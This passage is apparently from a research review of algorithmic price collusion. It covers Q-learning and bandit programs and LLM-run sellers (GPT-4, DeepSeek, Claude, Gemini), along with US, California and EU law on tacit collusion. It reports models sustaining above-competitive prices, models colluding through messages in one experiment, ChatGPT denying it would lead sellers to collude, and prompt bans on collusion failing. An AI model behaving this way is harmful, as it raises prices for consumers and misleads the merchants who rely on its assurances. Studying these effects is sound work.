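Banchio and Mantegazza call the cause spontaneous coupling. A Q-learner learns faster about the action it prefers than about the one it rarely tries. With a 10% exploration rate, an agent that prefers cooperating updates the value of cooperating in 95% of rounds and the value of defecting in only 5%. Once it prefers defecting, the rates reverse.

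The next table shows two such agents playing three rounds of the baseline game. They have a learning rate of 0.1, put no weight on later rounds and do not explore during these three. Just before these rounds, occasional experiments raised Alice's value of defecting above her value of cooperating.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) | Bob's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
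|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2.95, 3.00 | 2.95, 2.80 |
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 2.95, 3.10 | 2.66, 2.80 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 2.95, 2.89 | 2.66, 2.62 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2.96, 2.89 | 2.69, 2.62 |

Alice's defection lowers Bob's value of cooperating, so he defects in the next round. Mutual defection then gives each of them only 1, which lowers the value of defecting for both, and both go back to cooperating. Alice never cooperates while Bob defects in these rounds, so her value of cooperating still reflects their earlier mutual cooperation. But if Bob had valued defecting at 2.92 at the start, Alice would have gone back to cooperating alone in round 3 and received 0, and the two would have resumed cooperation together in round 6.

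To analyse these cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza used a fluid approximation, which averages out chance much as Izquierdo and colleagues did for slow learners. As the updates become smaller and more frequent, the values follow a differential equation whose slope is the average update. In the baseline game with 10% exploration, the equations for two agents with identical values are:

| | Both prefer cooperating | Both prefer defecting |
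|---|---|---|
| Change in value of cooperating | 0.95α × (2.85 − value) | 0.05α × (0.15 − value) |
| Change in value of defecting | 0.05α × (3.85 − value) | 0.95α × (1.15 − value) |

These equations describe the same cycle that Geng and colleagues later analysed. The value of defecting rises slowly and falls quickly, and these movements balance where the values of cooperating and defecting are both about 2.85. At that point the agents prefer cooperating about 97% of the time. The cycles of the ordinary game shrink to this point in the fluid version. The equations also have a second resting point, where both agents defect, and the starting values determine which point the agents reach.

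The link no longer holds when agents explore more often than a limit given by Geng and colleagues' formula. This limit is about 42% of rounds in the baseline game and 67% at g = 1.8, whereas researchers normally let their agents explore in 10% of rounds or fewer.

The link also breaks if an agent updates both values equally fast, which it can do by working out after every round what the other action would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that such an agent learns the dominant strategy in any game that has one, as long as every agent keeps exploring a little. In the fluid version, only the ratio of the learning rates matters, so multiplying them all by the same number makes no difference.

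The proof's main weakness is that it assumes Alice and Bob start with identical values. If they start with different values, the equations can behave chaotically, although in simulations the average amount of cooperation stayed close to the formula's value.

### Values learned while everyone is experimenting

Coupling explains cycles, but in about 64% of the 2020 simulations the firms settled on constant prices. Lambin's explanation covers these cases too. A program forms its first estimates while its rival is also choosing prices at random, and a price that does well against a random rival may do badly later, while one that does badly may later do well. If both programs then explore less over time, neither corrects its early errors.

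The spring-water market with seven possible prices shows how this could work. Suppose two programs that have no memory and give weight only to current profit experiment for a long time and then stop.

| Own price | Average profit against a random rival | Profit if both charge this price |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $15.7 | $10 |
| $4 | $20.6 | $16 |
| $6 | $18.0 | $18 |
| $8 | $11.4 | $16 |

Both programs start at $4, which has the highest estimate. Each earns $16 instead of the estimated $20.6, so the estimate for $4 falls. When it drops below $18, the programs try $6. If both switch in the same round, they earn $18 each and stay at $6, the monopoly price. A program that switches alone earns nothing and soon returns to $4. If the attempts keep failing, both programs settle at $4, because $16 is more than the $15.7 estimate for $2.

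Both $4 and $6 are above the $2 that firms would charge in the one-shot equilibrium, and a firm could profit by undercutting either price. It could earn $20 by cutting its price from $4 to $2, or $32 by cutting it from $6 to $4. At a learning rate of 0.1, one more experiment at $2 would raise the estimate for $2 to $16.1, which is enough to correct the mistake at $4.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries in an electricity market and reached a similar conclusion. They argue that apparent collusion can come from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication.

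### Two programs that jump to the same price

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, give coincidence a larger part. Their programs have no memory of past prices, but they do put weight on later rounds, and this has an odd side effect. Each update adds the discount factor d times the program's highest current value. A price that already has the highest value, Q, therefore keeps it only if the profit is at least (1 − d) × Q. With d at 0.95 and Q at 5, the program needs a profit of 0.25 to keep charging the same price with undiminished preference. This threshold works much like an aspiration level, and random play in the early rounds pushes it up. Xu and Zhao describe what happens next:

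1. The programs undercut each other, as competitors would.
2. Prices fall so low that even the firm that wins all the customers earns less than the threshold.
3. Both programs abandon the low prices and jump to higher ones. They usually land on different prices, and the undercutting begins again.
4. As exploration and the inflated values fade, both happen to jump to the same fairly high price. Its value rises while the values of the other prices stay put, and the gap becomes wide enough to survive an occasional cut by one firm.

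Macy's learners escape mutual defection in much the same way.

The high prices last only because exploration fades. Xu and Zhao proved that if the programs keep exploring, however rarely, only the competitive price is stochastically stable. From any other resting state, programs experimenting one at a time can bring prices down to that level. Xu and Zhao conclude that the programs collude because they have learned too little. In their simulations, collusion also weakened as the discount factor fell, and vanished at zero. They suggest setting a minimum price high enough that the firm charging it still earns more than the threshold, which would allow a little collusion but prevent much more.

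### Experiments that match by design

Some programs can experiment together without luck. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied "bandit" programs, which try to find the most profitable of several options. For each price, the program adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the average profit it has earned, where t is the current round and n is the number of times it has charged that price. It then picks the price with the highest total. The bonus makes it return to prices it has rarely charged, and it chooses at random only to break ties.

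Suppose two such programs play the baseline game, and each tries both actions in the first two rounds. If their moves match, both record 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If their moves differ, both record 0 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Either way their records are identical, so they make the same choice in every later round, where cooperating always brings 3 and defecting 1. Hansen and colleagues proved that the share of rounds in which the programs defect shrinks to zero.

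Random variation in demand disrupts this because it gives the programs different records. Hansen and colleagues simulated a market with 91 possible prices for two million rounds. The one-shot equilibrium price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80.

| Strength of the profit signal relative to noise | Median price | Pairs whose prices ended within a cent of each other | Median price if programs explore at random instead |
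|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 0.41 |

Barfuss and Meylahn found that sampling errors helped Q-learners with memory discover a cooperative rule. Noise has the opposite effect here because the bandit programs start out synchronized, and noise can only make their choices diverge.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, worked out how much matching such programs need. For each action, they measure the share of an agent's uses of it in which the other agent did the same. In the baseline game, cooperating has an average payoff of 3 times its matching share, and defecting has one of 4 minus 3 times its matching share. Cooperating therefore looks better if

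matching share when cooperating + matching share when defecting > 4/3

If the agents choose independently, the two matching shares add up to 1, and defecting looks better. Rounds of mutual defection help bring about cooperation later, as they do for Macy's learners, because they raise the matching share for defecting, which makes defecting look worse.

Whether the sum passes 4/3 depends on how the programs explore. Douglas and colleagues proved that identical programs that never randomise always end up colluding in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that explore at random in a fixed share of rounds never collude in the long run, and those whose exploration ends or fades sometimes do. For instance, if two programs choose at random for a while and then stick with whichever action has done better, the chance of collusion falls exponentially with the length of the random phase. In the baseline game,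 their approximation gives a chance of about 0.4% after 100 rounds.

Banchio and Mantegazza's agents also explore in a fixed share of rounds, yet they cooperate. The difference probably comes from the size of the updates. A bandit program averages all its past results for each action, so a single result changes the average more for an action it has rarely tried. These larger updates make up for the rarity of the trials, so the program learns about both actions at similar speeds, which breaks the coupling.

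### Rare shocks that feed on themselves

In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) built a model in which prices stay near the competitive level for long periods and then suddenly rise. Each of two firms sells 1 − p + 0.7p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ its rival's. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 0.77 and the monopoly price about 1.67. Each firm cares only about current profit but uses past prices to estimate how its rival's price moves with its own. Each firm's price is also subject to small, independent shocks.

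Because the shocks are independent, the estimated slope is normally close to zero, and each firm charges about 0.77. Occasionally the shocks happen to move both prices in the same direction for several rounds. Each firm then estimates a positive slope and expects its rival to follow a price increase. If the slope reaches 0.5, for example, the best price appears to be about 0.98. When both firms raise their prices to that level, the estimated slope increases further, and they raise prices again. Prices stop rising near 1.67, where the slope is 1. Once prices are no longer rising together, the independent shocks gradually bring the slope back towards zero. One firm cuts its price, the other undercuts it, and they return to 0.77.

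In a simulation with many such episodes, each firm earned an average of 0.68 per round, compared with 0.59 at the competitive price. The increase is about 37% of the possible gain from full collusion. The firms can also treat the rival's price as a constant, but they come to rely almost entirely on estimating a slope because it is more profitable.

An equation for the average path would miss all this, because it predicts that prices stay at 0.77. Cho and Williams instead used large deviation theory, which describes how likely rare events are and how they are most likely to happen. They used it to find the most likely series of shocks that would move the firms away from the equilibrium. In this case, the shocks push both prices in the same direction. The wait for such a series grows exponentially as the firms give less weight to each new observation.

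Making the shocks smaller doesn't prevent the escapes, because the estimated slope depends on whether prices move together, not on how far they move. The escapes disappear, however, as the number of firms grows. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic collusion and the minimum price Markov game*, similarly found that their market generally resisted tacit coordination, but that when coordination occurred, it relied heavily on self-reinforcing trends.

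### Learners that can condition on the past

Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studied programs that choose how much to produce based on a record of past play. He proved that the strategies they learn in the long run correspond to stable equilibria of a differential equation. If the record is just the last price, the programs can learn the one-shot equilibrium. With a richer record, that equilibrium can become impossible to learn, and the programs have a positive chance of learning to restrict output in one state and overproduce as punishment in another.

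Chang (2025) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion* a version of the folk theorem for a family of games that includes some markets of this kind. Learners who have enough patience and memory, know their own payoffs and rarely make mistakes have some chance of learning an approximate equilibrium close to any of the payoffs the folk theorem allows. Chance affects which equilibrium they learn, but once they have learned it, hardly any deviation would raise a learner's payoff.

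In the simulations in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), Q-learners also learned to punish price cuts, and the most successful ones used win-stay, lose-shift. When Q-learners shared a market with people, results varied greatly because people used such different strategies. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) report two ways that simulated trading programs sustained high profits without any agreement. One was a price-trigger strategy, in which a suspicious price movement sets off a punishment.

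### How closely the accounts match stochastic collusion

Macy's learners don't need memory or threats to cooperate. They escape mutual defection when their moves happen to match, which takes far longer if they learn in small steps. They then keep cooperating even though defecting would give them a higher payoff.

| Account | Memory or threats? | What has to coincide | Effect of step size | Lasts although a deviation would pay? |
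|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macy | No | A run of moves | Small steps delay escape enormously | Yes, if players make no mistakes |
| Xu and Zhao | No | Jumps to one price | High prices at a wide range of learning rates | Yes, once exploration fades |
| Cho and Williams | No | A run of price shocks | Small steps delay escape enormously | No, prices drift back |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | No | Changes of preference | Only the ratio between actions matters | Mostly, with interruptions |
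| Lambin | No | Periods of experimenting | Slow correction preserves errors | Yes, once exploration fades |
| Hansen and colleagues | No | Whole histories | Steps shrink automatically | Yes, if there is little noise |
| Possnig | Memory and punishment | Nothing | Steps shrink towards zero | No such deviation |

Xu and Zhao's account is the closest to stochastic collusion. The two agree exactly on memory, matching moves and persistence, and low profits even drive the programs out of competition, as disappointment drives Macy's learners. They differ on step size, because patience matters more than the learning rate in Xu and Zhao's account.

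Cho and Williams's model is mathematically closer to stochastic collusion. As in Izquierdo and colleagues' analysis of slow learners, the average path stays at a poor outcome, and only an improbable run of events leads away from it. But the firms in Cho and Williams's model always return to the poor outcome, whereas Bush-Mosteller learners with suitable aspirations eventually stay in cooperation.

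Spontaneous coupling partly matches stochastic collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza note its similarity to the aspiration models of Bendor, Ray and their colleagues, but from suitable starting values the average path already leads to cooperation, so the agents don't need a lucky run. Lambin's account also matches only partly, since programs can settle at a high price without a lucky joint move, as the firms that stay at $4 do. For Hansen and colleagues' programs, chance is an obstacle to high prices. Possnig's learners have nothing in common with Macy's except that both learn from experience.

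Even in the closest match, the players stay for different reasons. A Bush-Mosteller learner stays because she is satisfied, whereas a Q-learner stays at a high price because it underestimates what it could earn by undercutting. Only the Q-learner could use the true figure if it were given to both.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

The simplest test is to remove the programs' memory, which should lower prices if punishment keeps them high. Calvano and colleagues tried this in 2023 in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Programs that had no memory and explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

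Prices ended much higher when the programs began with "optimistic" starting values. Such a program initially overestimates the value of every price and tries another after each disappointing result. Programs with memory also charged high prices when they gave almost no weight to later rounds, so the threat of punishment can't have been the reason. With random exploration, by contrast, programs with memory reached more than 80% of monopoly profits, but only if they gave later rounds a lot of weight.

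However, Lambin reports that programs without memory still reach prices above the competitive level in the market from the 2020 study, and Xu and Zhao found collusion among programs that had no memory and explored at random. The studies use different markets and settings, which may explain part of the disagreement. Xu and Zhao's result also weakens the argument from patience. A low discount factor removes both the inflated values and the reason to fear punishment, so prices should fall under either explanation.

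Researchers can also force one program to cut its price and see whether the other punishes it. Calvano and colleagues found such punishment when the programs had memory, patience and random exploration. They found none when optimistic starting values had produced high prices without memory or patience. Learning has to be switched off before this test, because otherwise spontaneous coupling looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, as when Bob defected right after Alice and both then returned to cooperating.

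Retaliation can also occur when something else is keeping prices high. Epivent and Lambin noticed that the programs in the 2020 study punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Calvano and colleagues answer that some ordinary collusive strategies do this too, but they admit it is puzzling in programs that learn by trial and error.

If coincidence matters, prices should fall when the programs stop experimenting in step. Hansen and colleagues' results support this: when each program chose a random price in just 1% of rounds, prices fell almost to the competitive level. Smaller disturbances may not prevent collusion. When Douglas and colleagues gave two bandit programs different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games still ended in collusion, as did 38% when one program started up to 99 rounds before the other.

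The most informative test may be to show the algorithms what they would have earned at other prices. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared Q-learners that updated their estimate only for the price they had charged with Q-learners that updated their estimates for every price, using the profit each would have earned against the rival's actual price. The first group settled on high prices, while the second settled on competitive ones.

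Banchio and Mantegazza explain the result with a market in which firms charge either $0.50 or $2. Each earns $1 if both charge $2 and about $0.63 if both charge $0.50. A firm that charges $0.50 while the other charges $2 earns $1.25. An ordinary program that has settled at $2 may never learn that undercutting would earn more. A fully informed program raises its estimate of the profit from charging $0.50 in every round, and it cuts its price once that estimate exceeds $1. Once both programs have cut their prices, they learn in every round that charging $2 would have earned nothing, so they never return to it.

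Collusion sustained by punishment should survive this test, because a program that remembers past prices can learn that the extra $0.25 costs it more later. According to Calvano and colleagues, the informed programs in the study by Asker and his co-authors still learned genuine collusion when they could remember past prices and gave enough weight to future profits.

A firm could run a cruder test by using a better program than its rival's. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. They argue that progress in pricing software may therefore reduce this kind of collusion. Programs that had learned to punish would be harder to exploit because they would respond by cutting their own prices.

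## Language-model sellers and the law on collusion without agreement, since 2024

A shop no longer needs to train its own pricing program through long, costly trial and error. It can instead use a large language model such as GPT-4, which has learned from huge amounts of text and follows instructions in ordinary words. Sellers run by these models also reach high prices, though probably in a different way from Macy's learners. In both cases the firms make no agreement, which is a problem for competition law because it mostly targets agreements.

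### Two sellers run by GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. In that market, the one-shot Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller.

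Each pair of sellers played 300 rounds. In every round, each model received its instructions, the cost of a unit, both firms' prices over the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The models weren't given the demand formula or told that their rival was a computer.

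Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability", while the second stated that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of each version, prices mostly ended above the Nash level. They averaged about 1.69 with the second version and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues asked models given the first version about undercutting, they also answered correctly that it sells more, so a lack of information doesn't explain the gap.

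In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79, so the high prices weren't specific to GPT-4. Both models reached high prices within 300 rounds, whereas Q-learners in the same market needed hundreds of thousands.

### Do the models fear a price war?

The models' plans offer some evidence about why prices stayed high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in them mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

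To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the games to an early round, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influence prices, but each change is only about a twentieth of the monopoly markup.

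The evidence that the models punish price cuts is weaker. With the first version of the instructions, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was associated with a price about 0.01 lower from its rival in the next round. The models also tended to stay near their own previous price. Together, these two estimates imply that a lasting cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the rival's price by about 0.02. If both firms charged 1.80, a firm that cut its price to 1.70 would still earn about 6% more after its rival responded. Unless larger cuts provoke a much stronger reaction, GPT-4 may be avoiding a price war that its rival would not start.

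If fear of future punishment keeps prices high, impatient sellers should charge less. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, but the average price stayed at about 1.69, and price wars came up more often in the models' plans.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found the expected effect of patience with DeepSeek-R1. They set each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. Two patient sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price, a mixed pair charged 10% more, and two short-sighted sellers charged about the competitive price. The premium also fell to 7% when one seller had less access to its rival's past prices. Sellers who think about how a rival will react should behave like this, unlike Bush-Mosteller learners.

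### High prices without a lucky run

Every outcome changes a Bush-Mosteller learner's habits. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while it sets prices, and only the text in its prompt changes from round to round. The model can still respond to experience, for example by repeating a price that the history in its prompt shows was profitable. It also starts with whatever its training taught it about competition. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published antitrust cases and research papers influence its prices directly, though nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to particular documents.

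Some models have strong pricing tendencies before they receive any market feedback. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four models in a four-firm version of the same market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Sellers run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and those run by Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at 2.50 in all 220. Their prices started above the monopoly level, then fell and usually settled within about 30 rounds. Macy's learners, by contrast, have to move away from a poor outcome.

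Copies of the same model can also make matching moves without relying on chance. Four Gemini sellers all charge 3.00 in the first round because they have the same tendencies, much as identical bandit programs match because they have identical records. In 4 of 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00 even though each earned less than half the Nash profit.

### Twenty runs of the same market

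Chance may still play a part, because language models choose their words partly at random. If it does, identical markets should sometimes end very differently. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and intended the runs to differ only in this randomness. The next table covers the markets in which one model ran all four firms. Its profit-gain index is 0% at the Nash profit and 100% at the monopoly profit.

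| Model | Average profit gain | How the 20 runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 17 near monopoly profit, 3 partly collusive |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 16 near monopoly profit, 4 far above the monopoly price |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 5 near monopoly profit, 5 partly collusive, 10 near Nash profit |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 4 near monopoly profit, 14 far above the monopoly price, 2 below cost |

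These were the providers' cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or down to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

The DeepSeek markets are the best evidence that chance plays a part. The same model with the same instructions ended near the competitive price in half of the runs and well above it in most of the others. After the first 50 rounds, about 89% of the variation in profit was between runs rather than within them, so a market's profit usually stayed near the level it had reached. Early luck has a similarly lasting effect on Bush-Mosteller learners with low aspirations.

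Chance may not explain all of this variation. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days, and DeepSeek's average profit gain was 4% in the first and 43% in the second. A gap that large could arise by chance, but the provider could also have changed the model overnight.

If luck explains the variation, it may have acted largely through the first round, when DeepSeek's prices varied widely, rather than through a run of matching moves. Researchers could check by rewinding a low-priced market, as Fish and colleagues did with theirs, and continuing it many times from the same history. If the sellers resemble Macy's learners, prices in most copies should stay low for a while, and the copies that escape low prices should do so after several sellers happen to raise them together. If the other sellers regularly followed one seller's increase, reasoning would be a better explanation.

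The settled markets do resemble stochastic collusion in one respect, because high prices lasted with little retaliation between sellers. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18% of the time.

With some models, adding sellers brings prices closer to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 sellers set prices 36% above that level when there were three of them, 11% with four and 3% with five. But four Claude sellers in Lee's study still earned most of the monopoly profit, so the effect isn't the same for every model.

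### No agreement and no threat

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. Under either law, a firm may watch its rivals' public prices and decide independently how to respond, so charging the same high price as a rival is not illegal in itself.

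Cartels rarely leave a written contract, so American courts look for circumstantial evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors". Douglas and colleagues give examples such as efforts to communicate regularly and conduct against a firm's own interest. Their bandit programs reach high prices without communicating or having any information that a rival exists.

The economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, which Cho and Williams quote, requires a scheme of rewards and punishments but no agreement. Stochastic collusion, as in Macy's learners, would also fall outside this definition, though Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would meet it.

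A seller that fails to undercut a high price may seem to be acting against its own interest, as a cartel member would, but its owner could reply that the program never learned that undercutting is profitable. Cho and Williams conclude that a joint rise to the cartel price is not evidence of collusion without inside information about the algorithm. Douglas and colleagues cite research showing that even an auditor with a program's data and learning algorithm may be unable to tell whether the program has learned to overcharge.

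A merchant also can't rule out collusion by asking the language model about it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the reply was no. A merchant could accept that reply in good faith and still charge collusive prices.

Language models that can talk to each other raise a more familiar problem, because their messages could at least serve as evidence of an agreement. Fish and colleagues describe an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models communicated with each other to collude.

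### The rules in late 2026

The US Justice Department applies its existing rules to pricing software. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the department's Daniel Glad has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. In a speech that Fish and colleagues quote, he warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department's long-running case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerns information that competitors share through the software, a link that is absent when learners share nothing.

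In January 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight other Democrats introduced the *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*. It would ban pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' nonpublic data, and it would create an audit tool for enforcers. The ban wouldn't apply to a program that learns only from its own profits or from prices that anyone can see. As of September 2026, LegiScan showed no progress on the bill beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

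California went further with AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to all markets. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the bill clarifies that firms break the state's antitrust law if they use a common pricing algorithm to advance a price-fixing conspiracy. The law also forbids coercing others into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends.

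The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic accountability*). Public data count too (Alston & Bird, 2025). Two shops that separately use the same language model and give it each other's posted prices might therefore meet the definition, but they would break the law only if they also conspired or coerced someone. Learners that share no software would not meet the definition.

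AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. Paul Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* explains that a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Firms whose programs reached high prices independently could therefore face more lawsuits, but plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement to win.

Other states have focused on rental housing. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, give the example of New York's law on algorithmic rent recommendations. The law doesn't apply to shops or petrol stations, whatever software they use.

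In the EU, Article 102 may apply to collusion without an agreement, because it prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold collectively. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102*, which it adopted on September 3, 2026, mention such collective dominance. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission has rarely acted against collective dominance that rests on tacit coordination, but may still do so, for instance when firms use algorithms.

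This could in principle apply to independent learners in a market with few sellers, but the Commission would first have to show that they were collectively dominant. Another obstacle is that the guidelines deal with conduct that excludes competitors, whereas learners that settle on a high price harm their customers directly. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority explained in *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026), though national courts may take guidance from them.

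### Regulating prices or programs

One way to close the gap is to regulate prices however they arose. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them, and that nobody can fully inspect a language model's reasoning. There are also signs of harm outside the laboratory. Lee cites research on German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

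The main difficulty is establishing what the competitive price would have been. Experimenters can calculate it because they wrote the demand formula, but a regulator has to estimate it, and a high price may simply reflect high costs or strong demand. Profits can also be misleading. In Lee's all-GPT markets, the average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price, yet the firms earned less on average than they would have at the Nash price.

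Deciding which firm to hold responsible would also be hard. When Lee put two Gemini sellers in a market with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's high opening price helped keep market prices high. But the DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less, 1.79 on average against 1.85, and had a profit gain of 87% against Gemini's 59%. A rule against leading prices up would therefore target the Gemini sellers, even though they gained less, and a rule based on profit would target the DeepSeek sellers, which had followed.

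The alternative is to regulate how the programs work. A ban on using competitors' prices would make deliberate retaliation harder, but Douglas and colleagues' programs reached high prices without seeing their competitors' prices. Regulators could instead require programs to keep experimenting at random, which prevents lasting collusion between bandit programs. But firms would lose profit by repeatedly trying prices they had good reason to think were worse. The rule also might not work for other kinds of programs, since Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners cooperated despite constant exploration.

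The evidence for encouraging firms to use different programs is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that prices stayed close to competitive levels when DeepSeek-R1 faced a Q-learner. But Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed markets and markets with a single model, and the most profitable combination was two Gemini sellers with two Claude sellers.

The evidence on whether telling language models not to collude works is also mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested sellers run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash that chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, prohibiting collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

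Regulators could test programs before firms use them, but a few tests would be unreliable because outcomes vary by chance. Five of Lee's 20 all-DeepSeek markets ended near the monopoly profit. If the true chance is one in four, a regulator who ran three tests would see no such outcome 42% of the time. Ten tests would reduce that to about 6%, but only for that market, set of rivals and version of the model.

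Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that when laws are vague and differ from place to place, firms are unsure how to avoid penalties. This objection is especially strong for independent learners, because a firm may be unable to predict whether its program will settle on a high price. An authority could partly address this problem by warning the firm first and penalizing it only if it then left the program unchanged.
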